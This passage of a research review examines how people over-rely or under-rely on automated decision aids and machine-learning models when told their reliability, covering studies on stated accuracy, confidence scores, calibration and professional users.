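The two groups took part in separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. The comparison is also imprecise. Based on the published results, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of knowing the figure is about −3 to +4 points. Deferring to the aid in an extra tenth of disagreements would gain a person a little under 2 points, so knowing the figure could have made people defer considerably more often without the researchers detecting it. But people who knew the figure still scored 9 points below the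 aid, and even a 4-point benefit would have left most of that gap.

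## Why do operators over-use an unreliable aid after being warned?

Studies have found much less evidence that people over-use a poor aid after hearing how poor it is than that they under-use a good one. Bartlett and McCarley's participants used a 60% reliable aid almost as well as possible. When Manzey and colleagues showed people that at least half of their alerts were false, hardly anyone then acted on nearly all of them. In Du and colleagues' study, students who knew that only about half of the alerts were correct seldom acted on one without looking for themselves. The people Gegoff and colleagues warned about a 65% reliable aid under-used its correct recommendations.

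Operators do sometimes over-use an unreliable aid. The product inspectors in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment did worse with a 70% reliable aid than they had alone. People also agreed too often with a 60% reliable phishing detector that missed phishing emails, at least until they got feedback. In both tasks, participants could look at the raw material at any time. An operator who has to neglect something else to check a poor aid should find it harder to resist.

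### When checking is expensive

Over-use is most worrying when operators have two jobs at once. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they often do so to save mental effort for their other tasks.

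Whether that is a mistake depends on what a check costs. Schuler sets out a general rule, proposed by Yang, for an operator whose checks always reveal the truth. If p is the chance that an alert is correct, she should check it when

cost of a check / (value of a hit + cost of a miss) < p < 1 − cost of a check / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

In the earlier example, an error lost 10 points and a check lost 2, so alerts were worth checking when they were between 20% and 80% likely to be correct. Suppose the operator's second task gets busier and each check now loses 4 points. The range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, so an alert that is 65% likely to be correct is no longer worth checking, and she should follow it. If a check loses 5 points or more, no alert is worth checking. An experimenter who counted only the false alerts she accepted would conclude that she was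 over-using the aid, even though she was making the best choice available.

A warning doesn't reduce the time or effort needed to check an aid's alerts, so an operator who hears that her aid is right 65% of the time may believe the figure completely and still have good reason to follow every alert.

However, people don't always over-use an aid when checking it takes a lot of time or points. Du's students lost about 4 points each time they looked at the photographs and only 5 for a wrong answer, yet they still looked far too often. A controlled test would give everyone the same poor aid and the same warning, and vary only how much time or how many points a check takes.

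### Is there a level below which an aid does harm?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments to find out how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be to be useful. As Schuler summarises their result, an aid did more good than harm when it was right more than about 70% of the time. Below that level the harm was greater, and people can do worse with the aid than without it.

The level can't depend on the aid alone. Any aid that does better than chance provides some information, so an ideal operator would give a poor aid a little weight and do slightly better than she would without it. An operator does worse with the aid only if she gives it too much weight or loses time attending to it. The table shows how much this weight matters for someone with a d′ of 2, who is right on 84.1% of images without the aid and whose errors are independent of the aid's. She has a 60% reliable aid and combines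 its answers with her own evidence in the best way, given what she believes about it.

| How reliable she thinks the 60% aid is | Her accuracy with it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 84.1% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 77.4% |

This aid can raise the operator's accuracy by at most half a point, but can lower it by nearly seven points if she believes the aid is very reliable. Telling her its true reliability is therefore useful mainly for preventing that loss of accuracy.

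Suppose she treated every aid as if it were right 90% of the time, which is roughly what Mayer's students expected of automated systems in general. She would do better with an aid than without one only if it was right on more than 73% of images. For people who are right 69% or 93% of the time without an aid, the break-even points are 68% and 74%. All three values are close to Wickens and Dixon's 70%, which is about what we would expect if people trusted every aid as much as a very good one deserves.

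The match may be partly luck. The people who sorted minerals gave their 93% reliable aid only as much weight as a 76% reliable one deserves, so they didn't trust every aid that much. Someone with a d′ of 2 who treated every aid as 75% reliable would break even with an aid that was actually 63% reliable.

Later experiments don't support a single reliability cutoff either. Bartlett and McCarley's 60% reliable aid merely failed to help, while Wiczorek and Meyer's 70% reliable one seems to have done harm. A supervisor deciding whether to buy an aid would learn more from testing her own operators with and without it, while they do their other work, than from applying a 70% cutoff.

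### Can one habit produce both errors?

Schuler's meta-analysis covered 22 studies, published between 1996 and mid-2021, in which people did at least two tasks at once and could follow an aid, ignore it or check it. When the share of correct alerts was 10 percentage points higher, people followed alerts without checking about 7 points more often. When the share of correct silences was 10 points higher, they followed silences without checking about 9 points more often. When the aid's overall reliability was 10 points higher, they followed it without checking about 6 points more often.

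An ideal operator would check every alert until the aid was reliable enough to follow without checking, and then check none. Operators whose dependence rises gradually with the aid's reliability will follow too many alerts from aids below that threshold and too few from aids above it.

When roughly 70% of alerts were correct, people in Schuler's data followed alerts unchecked about as often as they checked them. Assuming an exactly even split at that level, the slope implies that they would follow 65% of alerts unchecked when 90% were correct, and 35% when half were correct. The table shows how many more points per alert they would lose than under the best policy if the penalty for an error is 10 points.

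| | Alerts 90% correct | Alerts 50% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed without checking | 65% | 35% |
| Best policy | Follow all | Check all |
| Extra loss if a check costs 2 points | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Extra loss if a check costs 4 points | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Operators whose reliance changes too little with the aid's reliability can therefore over-use unreliable aids and under-use reliable ones, without any special cause for over-use. The same behaviour loses more through over-use when checking takes little effort, and more through under-use when it takes a lot.

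Schuler suggests that people check appropriately, because they switch from checking an aid to following it near 70% reliability, the level that Wickens and Dixon found. But that level concerns whether an aid is better than no aid, not whether its alerts should be checked. The switching point is also uncertain, because only three articles reported how often people checked alerts and only two how often they checked when the aid was silent.

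People can react much more sharply than the pooled slopes suggest. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which unchecked compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of correct alerts dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey thought people reacted more strongly to the drop for silences because they wanted to avoid missing events.

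Operators' average use of an aid can also change gradually even when individuals change abruptly, as happened with the students in the drone task. If operators differ in how reliable an aid must be before they follow it, those who over-use poor aids may not be the same people who under-use good ones. A supervisor who urged everyone to be more careful would then help the first group but lead the second to use good aids even less. Researchers would have to give the same people both good and poor aids to find out whether the two groups differ.

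Schuler also found that, in studies that didn't record whether people had checked, agreement with aids rose by about 8 points for every 10 points of reliability. This steeper slope isn't evidence that people used the aids better, since agreement rises with reliability even among people who ignore the aid.

An aid's reliability may affect operators' trust in it more than their use of it. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which higher reliability increased trust about twice as strongly as it increased dependence. A warning can therefore lower an operator's trust in an aid without changing her use of it much.

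### An aid that is right half the time

Over-use is easy to see when an aid is no better than a coin toss, because operators do best by ignoring it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments with such an aid, each with 36 students. The students saw shapes for up to two seconds and judged whether each was closer to a circle or an ellipse. One aid was right on 82% of trials and another on 50%, and each had a different on-screen avatar. The students got feedback after every trial, but the researchers do not report telling them either aid's accuracy.

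In the first experiment, students spent a session of 400 trials with each aid and another session without one. With the 82% aid, they were clearly more accurate when its suggestion was right than when it was wrong. With the 50% aid, the difference was not significant. They had apparently learned to disregard it, though it still made them slower, but not less accurate, than they were alone.

Comparing operators' accuracy when the aid is right with their accuracy when it is wrong is a good way to detect over-use that barely changes average accuracy. If someone with a d′ of 2 treated the 50% aid as if it were right 60% of the time, she would classify 89% of images correctly when the aid was right and 79% when it was wrong. Her average accuracy would be only half a point lower than without the aid.

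The first experiment may make people look more discerning than they are. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, because they took this as a sign that the students weren't engaging with the task. But someone who over-uses an aid would produce the same result.

In the second experiment, the two aids and the unaided trials came in random order. On difficult shapes, students were again more accurate when the suggestion was right, and this time the effect did not clearly depend on which aid made the suggestion. The researchers suggest that students concentrated on judging each suggestion because they could not easily keep track of each aid's record. Students' average accuracy with the 50% aid was still not significantly lower than with no aid.

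Disclosure might prevent over-use in this case. The students got enough feedback to tell the two aids apart, but had little time to connect each suggestion with the right aid's record. A reliability figure beside each avatar would save them that work, but would help only if they had time to consider it.

### Busy operators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In a simulation, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% in the other two. Ranes and colleagues do not mention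 telling the aviators how reliable it was in each trial.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. Their use depended far more on the task. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continual attention, so handing them over frees the most time. The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

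Aviators who used automation more scored better, by about one point for each additional 10% of the time, so even the 70%-reliable automation may have been worth using. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they over-used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both levels of reliability as good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference, since the researchers varied reliability by adjusting how quickly and precisely the automation worked, and each trial was short. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

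The experiment nevertheless suggests why a warning may do little for a busy operator. If she decides whether to use automation based on how much help she needs, being told how reliable it is won't affect her decision. Consistent with this, Short cites a study by Ku and colleagues (2025) in which trust predicted dependence less well when workload was high.

Believing that a task is hard can make people use an aid more. In a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people were more likely to use an aid when told the task was difficult, whether or not it was. But when the supposedly difficult task also offered a higher reward, they tended to rely more on their own abilities. Higher stakes may therefore limit over-use in some jobs, although they could also lead operators to overrule a good aid.

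### Choosing a source known to be worse

Experience and workload complicate most of these experiments. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, came closer to isolating the effect of a stated reliability figure. They asked 37 French student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators to choose between two satellite images of a possible target, one from a soldier on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Before each of 64 choices, participants saw each source's reliability (20%, 50%, 70% or 90%) as a number and on a gauge. They had five seconds to choose, and the paper does not mention any feedback.

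The researchers had selected pairs in which people were equally likely to choose either image, so participants had little to go on apart from the stated figures and the kind of source.

| Stated reliability | Choice | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier more reliable | Soldier | 76% | 89% |
| Drone more reliable | Drone | 63% | 72% |
| Equal | Soldier | 60% | 71% |

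Most participants clearly used the figures, but they still chose the source they knew to be less reliable in 11% to 37% of cases. Such choices can substantially reduce accuracy. If a 70% reliable soldier and a 90% reliable drone disagree, their errors are independent and one of them is right, the drone will be right in 79% of cases. A student who sided with the drone 63% of the time, with no way to tell when it was wrong, would be right in 58%.

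Participants favoured the human source, a soldier, over the AI source, a drone. Both the students and the operational aircrew followed the more reliable source less often when it was the drone. When the stated reliabilities were equal, the aircrew preferred the soldier, while the students' preference for the soldier was not quite statistically significant. Marchand and colleagues had expected the aircrew, who were older and more experienced, to prefer the AI. The aircrew may have trusted the soldier because they had worked with soldiers on real missions, in which case they were combining the stated reliability with what they already knew.

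Some participants may have chosen the less reliable source because they found its image more convincing, since the instructions asked them to pick the image they thought showed the target. The images were balanced on average, but individual participants may still have found one more convincing than the other. They also had only five seconds to read two reliability figures and compare two images. The experiment is good evidence that stated figures influence choices without fully determining them, but it doesn't show how people would react to a poor aid after seeing it fail.

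### High expectations and good excuses

An operator who expects automation to be right 90% of the time may not fully accept a warning that her aid is right only 60% of the time. If she gives her expectation and the warning equal weight, she will treat the aid as 75% reliable. With a d′ of 2, she would then be right on about 83% of images, which is much better than the 77% she would get if she ignored the warning but slightly worse than the 84% she would get without the aid.

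High expectations explain early over-use better than they explain persistent over-use. Marchand and colleagues describe an experiment by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015) in which people tended at first to choose an automated adviser over a human one, then moved towards the human with experience. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues (2015) in which people who expected the most from automation were more sensitive to changes in its reliability.

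Some kinds of automation have a reputation that new reliability figures may not easily change. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were right either 70% or 90% of the time. Participants reported high trust in the forecasts at both levels, though trust and dependence rose with reliability. They tended to follow the 90% forecasts less than they should have, as would be expected if dependence rises too slowly with reliability.

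Marchand and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias, the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of looking carefully for information, has persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Like a reliability figure, an instruction to verify doesn't reduce the operator's workload or provide more time to do the work.

A warning can even increase over-use if it gives a reason for the errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain with the help of an aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Those who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

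Operators may take an unexplained error as a sign that the whole aid is faulty, but they see an error with a known cause as an exception. Explaining errors therefore helps if the aid is good and operators would otherwise abandon it. If the aid is poor, the explanation makes operators more willing to excuse its errors, even though the errors are just as frequent.

Talone's participants, by contrast, benefited from knowing what made their robot fail, because they could see which kind of environment it was in. Knowing why an aid fails is useful in this way only if it helps the operator recognise when errors are likely. If a guard is told that her detector often misreads bags with laptops, she can open those bags. But if she is told that clutter confuses it, and nearly every bag is cluttered, she has a reason to excuse its mistakes and still can't tell which bags to open.

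## Do the findings hold when the aid is a machine-learning model?

Most of the findings hold when the aid is a machine-learning model. People follow a model more when they are told that it is very accurate, but the effect is small and shrinks once they learn how the model performed on their own cases. Even people who know that a model is highly accurate are much less accurate than the model. The main difference is in the information users get. A model's stated reliability comes from test data that may not resemble the user's cases, and many models also attach a confidence score to each prediction.

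### Accuracy on test data and accuracy in use

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as past X-rays with the correct diagnoses. Its developers keep some examples out of training and test the model on them. The model's test accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right, and this is usually the figure that users hear.

A model's test accuracy, like the manufacturer's figure for the baggage detector, can be precise and still wrong for the user's cases. The test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a model tested on one hospital's X-rays may do worse at a hospital with older machines or sicker patients.

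Laypeople may not consider where a model's training data came from. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models. Their choices depended mostly on the amount of training data, the algorithm's source and its stated accuracy. They paid less attention to whether the training data was relevant, although that largely determines whether a model's test accuracy will hold in use.

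A confidence score is a model's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is correct. Like the ratings in the mineral task, it can show users which predictions to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Many models are poorly calibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

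### A test figure and a local figure

Yin and her colleagues examined whether people still use a model's test accuracy after they learn how the model did on their own cases. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people recruited online predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while the others were told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set and saw a reminder with every prediction.

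All four accuracy figures were true, because the team had built four models with those test accuracies. The team then picked 40 dates on which the models made identical predictions, 80% of them correct. After 20 dates, each participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's.

Before that screen, people who had been told 90% or 95% followed the model more often, and reported more trust in it, than people who had been told 60% or 70% or given no figure. A bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference. This is clearer evidence that a stated figure changes behaviour than the phishing experiments, where a percentage changed people's ratings but not their use of the detector. Yin's sample was much larger, and she also counted how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, which is a more sensitive measure than agreement.

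The low figures of 60% and 70% did not make people noticeably more cautious than hearing no figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) found that when people judged whether reviews were deceptive, a stated accuracy of only 50% still raised their trust in the model's predictions. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency. A later experiment on the same kind of task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant effect of an accuracy statement on trust, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

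Yin's participants never learned the outcomes of individual dates. They saw the model's "observed accuracy" only as a percentage on a screen, so the experiment compares two stated figures, one from a test and one from the participant's own cases. It can't show how stating a figure compares with letting people watch a model succeed and fail.

Seeing the local figure reduced the test figure's influence but did not eliminate it. The test figure explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. Explained variation depends on the square of the differences between groups, so those differences shrank by about half. If switching rises in proportion to belief, people gave the test figure slightly less weight than 20 cases of their own. That is far too little weight if the test cases closely resembled their own cases, but it may be reasonable if the two sets differed.

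Yin's other two experiments varied the local figure as well.

| Participants | Stated test accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Effect of the test figure on later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Present, but smaller than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| 757 (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Present |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Present |

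The results with 757 people resemble those for conventional aids with false figures, where a figure that was too high lost its influence over time but one that was too low did not. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer of 20 dates right about once in 17,000 tries, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% would get all 20 right about once in 27,000. Participants therefore had about equally strong grounds to reject either figure, but only the inflated one lost its detectable influence. This pattern is less certain because, in the experiment with 1,042 people, the test figure still had an effect after a local accuracy of 55%.

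The screen also showed participants their own accuracy. In the first experiment, people followed the model more after seeing the screen, even if they had been told the model was 95% accurate and then learned that it had been right on only 80% of their dates. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model's accuracy. The rest learned that they were less accurate than the model, which seems to have mattered more than the model's disappointing score. Everyone saw the screen, so some of the increase could have come from practice or fatigue. But the result supports the idea that people under-use good aids partly because they overrate themselves.

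The one exception was among people who had been told the model was 90% accurate before it scored 55%. Those who had done even worse than the model did not follow it more. An exaggerated accuracy figure may therefore put people off a model that could still help them.

### Accuracy or confidence?

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added confidence scores to the same task. Each of 1,224 people worked with a model whose scores were always either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The model's stated test accuracy was 60% or 90%, and it was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates. On the last 20 dates, every group saw the same predictions, 80% of them correct. Participants also estimated the chance that each prediction was correct.

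The table shows how much each kind of information mattered over the last 20 dates. Each number is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread between individuals.

| Comparison | Estimated chance that predictions were correct | Agreement | Switching | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
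| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Accuracy of 95% or 55% on the first 20 dates | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores changed what participants said about the predictions but not how they used them. The researchers suspect that participants started from the displayed score when making their own estimate, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. If so, the estimates partly reflect the displayed score and overstate how much participants believed it.

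Participants had some reason to ignore the confidence scores. For three of the four models, the scores had a correlation of less than 0.3 with whether the prediction was correct, so they barely separated good predictions from bad ones. People did not follow a model with high scores more than one with low scores, but each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison could not show whether they would trust a single model more on its confident predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people did trust a model more when its confidence was higher.

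The stated accuracy had a small effect on behaviour. Before the screen, among people whose model was right 55% of the time, those told it was 90% accurate agreed with it on 2.9 percentage points more of the dates than those told 60%, and switched to its prediction 5.5 points more often when they had first disagreed with it. After the screen, a high stated accuracy led to more switching only if the model had also done well on the first 20 dates.

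Most participants needed the model more than they realised. On their own, they were right on 54% of the first 20 dates and 63% of the last 20. If a person is right 63% of the time and her errors are independent of the model's, she should overrule an 80% reliable model on only about one date in 100.

### A 90% accurate detector and a score of 65%

Under-use was even more severe in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022). People judged whether 18 faces were real or computer-generated, then judged 18 more with a detector's answer above each image. One detector was right 60% of the time and another 90%. Some groups of about 50 people were told their detector's true accuracy, others were told the other detector's accuracy, and comparison groups were given no figure.

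| What people heard | 60% detector: accuracy | 60% detector: agreement | 90% detector: accuracy | 90% detector: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| "60%" | 59.6% | 55.7% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| "90%" | 60.8% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 65.4% |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that telling people a detector's accuracy improves their performance. Their table supports this only for the 90% detector, where accuracy was 2 points higher when people were told the true figure. That gain could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.7 to +6.5 points. With the 60% detector, accuracy was about a point lower when people were told the true figure.

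The effect on agreement is more credible because another experiment found a similar one. People told that the detectors were 90% accurate agreed with them 3 to 4 percentage points more often than people told 60%, close to the 2.9 points that Rechkemmer and Yin found with speed dates. In both tasks, a 30-point difference in stated accuracy changed agreement by only about a tenth as much.

In Boyd's experiment, people who knew that their detector of computer-generated faces was 90% reliable were right about only 65% of the faces. Someone who called every face computer-generated would have scored 67%, because two thirds of them were. Participants working alone were right about 56% of the time, so the detector closed only about a quarter of the gap between their accuracy and its own. In Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments, people closed between 36% and 50% of that gap.

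The procedure may have made matters worse, because after each answer participants had to mark the parts of the face that had led them to it. Participants who simply trusted the detector would have had to invent a reason, unlike those who judged the face themselves.

Boyd and colleagues also suggest that people can sense a detector's accuracy without being told. People who weren't told the accuracy agreed with the detector that was right 90% of the time on 63% of faces, and with one that was right only 10% of the time on 48%. But as in the phishing task, people who ignored the detectors would show most of the same gap, agreeing with them on about 55% and 45% of faces.

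He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that explaining a model's accuracy with familiar comparisons did not help people use its advice more appropriately. The researchers were testing whether people fail to act on an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. Participants made loan decisions before and after seeing the model's advice. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability. Showing people their own score can correct that mistake, as it seems to have done in Yin's experiments, but explaining the model's accuracy better can't.

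### A week of real use

All of these experiments were short. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 American gig drivers, who carried passengers or delivered food, as they used a scheduling tool for up to seven days. The tool recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. It gave no accuracy figure. Some drivers saw a single estimate, while others saw a range from a bad outcome to a good one, which also indicates how far off the tool may be.

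Drivers given a range trusted the tool more at the start than drivers given a single weekly estimate (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). After the week, the two groups trusted it almost equally (3.5 and 3.6). The early benefit of describing the uncertainty seems to have faded with use, as the effect of a stated figure often does. But a second version of the range, with more cautious wording, did not raise early trust, and each group had only about a dozen people.

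Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they thought their earnings had matched or beaten its estimate. They were also more likely to keep using it, even at the same level of trust. The researchers describe this as an effect of perceived accuracy, but their measure counted an estimate as accurate even if it was far too low, as when a driver earned twice the estimate. Some of the effect may therefore come from good earnings rather than perceived accuracy.

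The tool used simple averages of past earnings instead of a trained model. Of the 51 drivers, 18 did not finish the week. Like the guard at the scanner, the drivers got incomplete feedback, because they never learned what they would have earned in the hours they skipped.

### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score can have a large effect when people have little other information. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

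| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in the AI's confidence scores, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that its scores were wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants may have paid less attention to confidence because they also saw the model's test accuracy next to every score.

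Li and colleagues then told 126 new people during practice whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback after each photograph. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often. But they also rejected correct advice more often, so their results did not significantly improve.

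People who learned that the underconfident AI was better than its scores suggested had reason to follow it more, but their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4. They apparently treated one fault as a sign of general unreliability, much as operators do with unexplained errors. They received disclosure and feedback together, so either could have caused the drop.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that correcting a model's probabilities before people saw them changed neither people's trust nor how closely their decisions followed the numbers. In the study, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity based on a rain forecast, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Everyone saw the true outcome after each of 20 cases.

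The correction may have been too small to notice. The uncorrected probabilities were off by an average of 9 points for rain and 6 for loans, and the corrected ones by less than 1. With 20 cases and 30 to 35 people per group, few participants could have detected that difference. Most of Li's participants also failed to notice a 10-point error, but it still affected how often they took the advice.

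Nizri and colleagues also tried exaggerating the corrected probabilities. They relied on prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options, in which a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value taken from a survey of Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To make an event feel 80% likely, a forecaster would have to state about 91%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed these exaggerated probabilities more closely than probabilities that had only been corrected, but their reported trust did not change.

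Trust and use again did not change together, but following a model more closely does not mean making better decisions. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actions. Exaggerating the probabilities spreads them further apart, which tends to raise that correlation even if people respond to each number as before. A better test would compare how many activities people needlessly cancelled and how many bad loans they approved.

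There is some evidence that exaggerating a model's confidence can improve decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overconfident models made people more accurate, but Li's overconfident AI made people less accurate. Exaggeration should help people who would otherwise reject too much good advice and harm those who would accept bad advice, so its effect depends on the task. It also gives users a false figure, which they may later discover is false.

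### Newer results and professional users

Recent experiments still find severe under-use. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37% of questions correctly alone and 50% after seeing its answer. If the AI did as well on these questions as on earlier ones, they closed about a third of the gap between their own accuracy and the AI's. Explaining the AI's answer did not raise their accuracy further. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the result is close to those for faces and simple detectors.

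Few such experiments involve professionals. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used novices and two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. Professionals may know more than novices about how a model's test cases differ from their own cases, but they may also be more confident in their own judgement.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* describes an experiment in which three radiologists looked for a bowel blockage on children's X-rays, with and without an AI model. The experiment tested the effect of using the model, not the effect of telling the radiologists how accurate it was.

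| | Blockages found | Healthy cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with the model | 47.6% | 93.0% |
| Model alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

With the model, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms but did not find more blockages. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.7 to 1.4, still below the model's 1.8. This is close to the result expected if a radiologist reported a blockage only when she and the model both detected one. If their errors were independent, a radiologist following that rule would find 41% of blockages and correctly clear 96% of healthy cases.

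Knowing that the model was about 82% accurate overall would not have shown these radiologists what they were doing wrong, because they were already making good use of its all-clears. They needed to know how often they had dismissed a blockage that the model had correctly flagged. A hospital could work that out from its own past cases.
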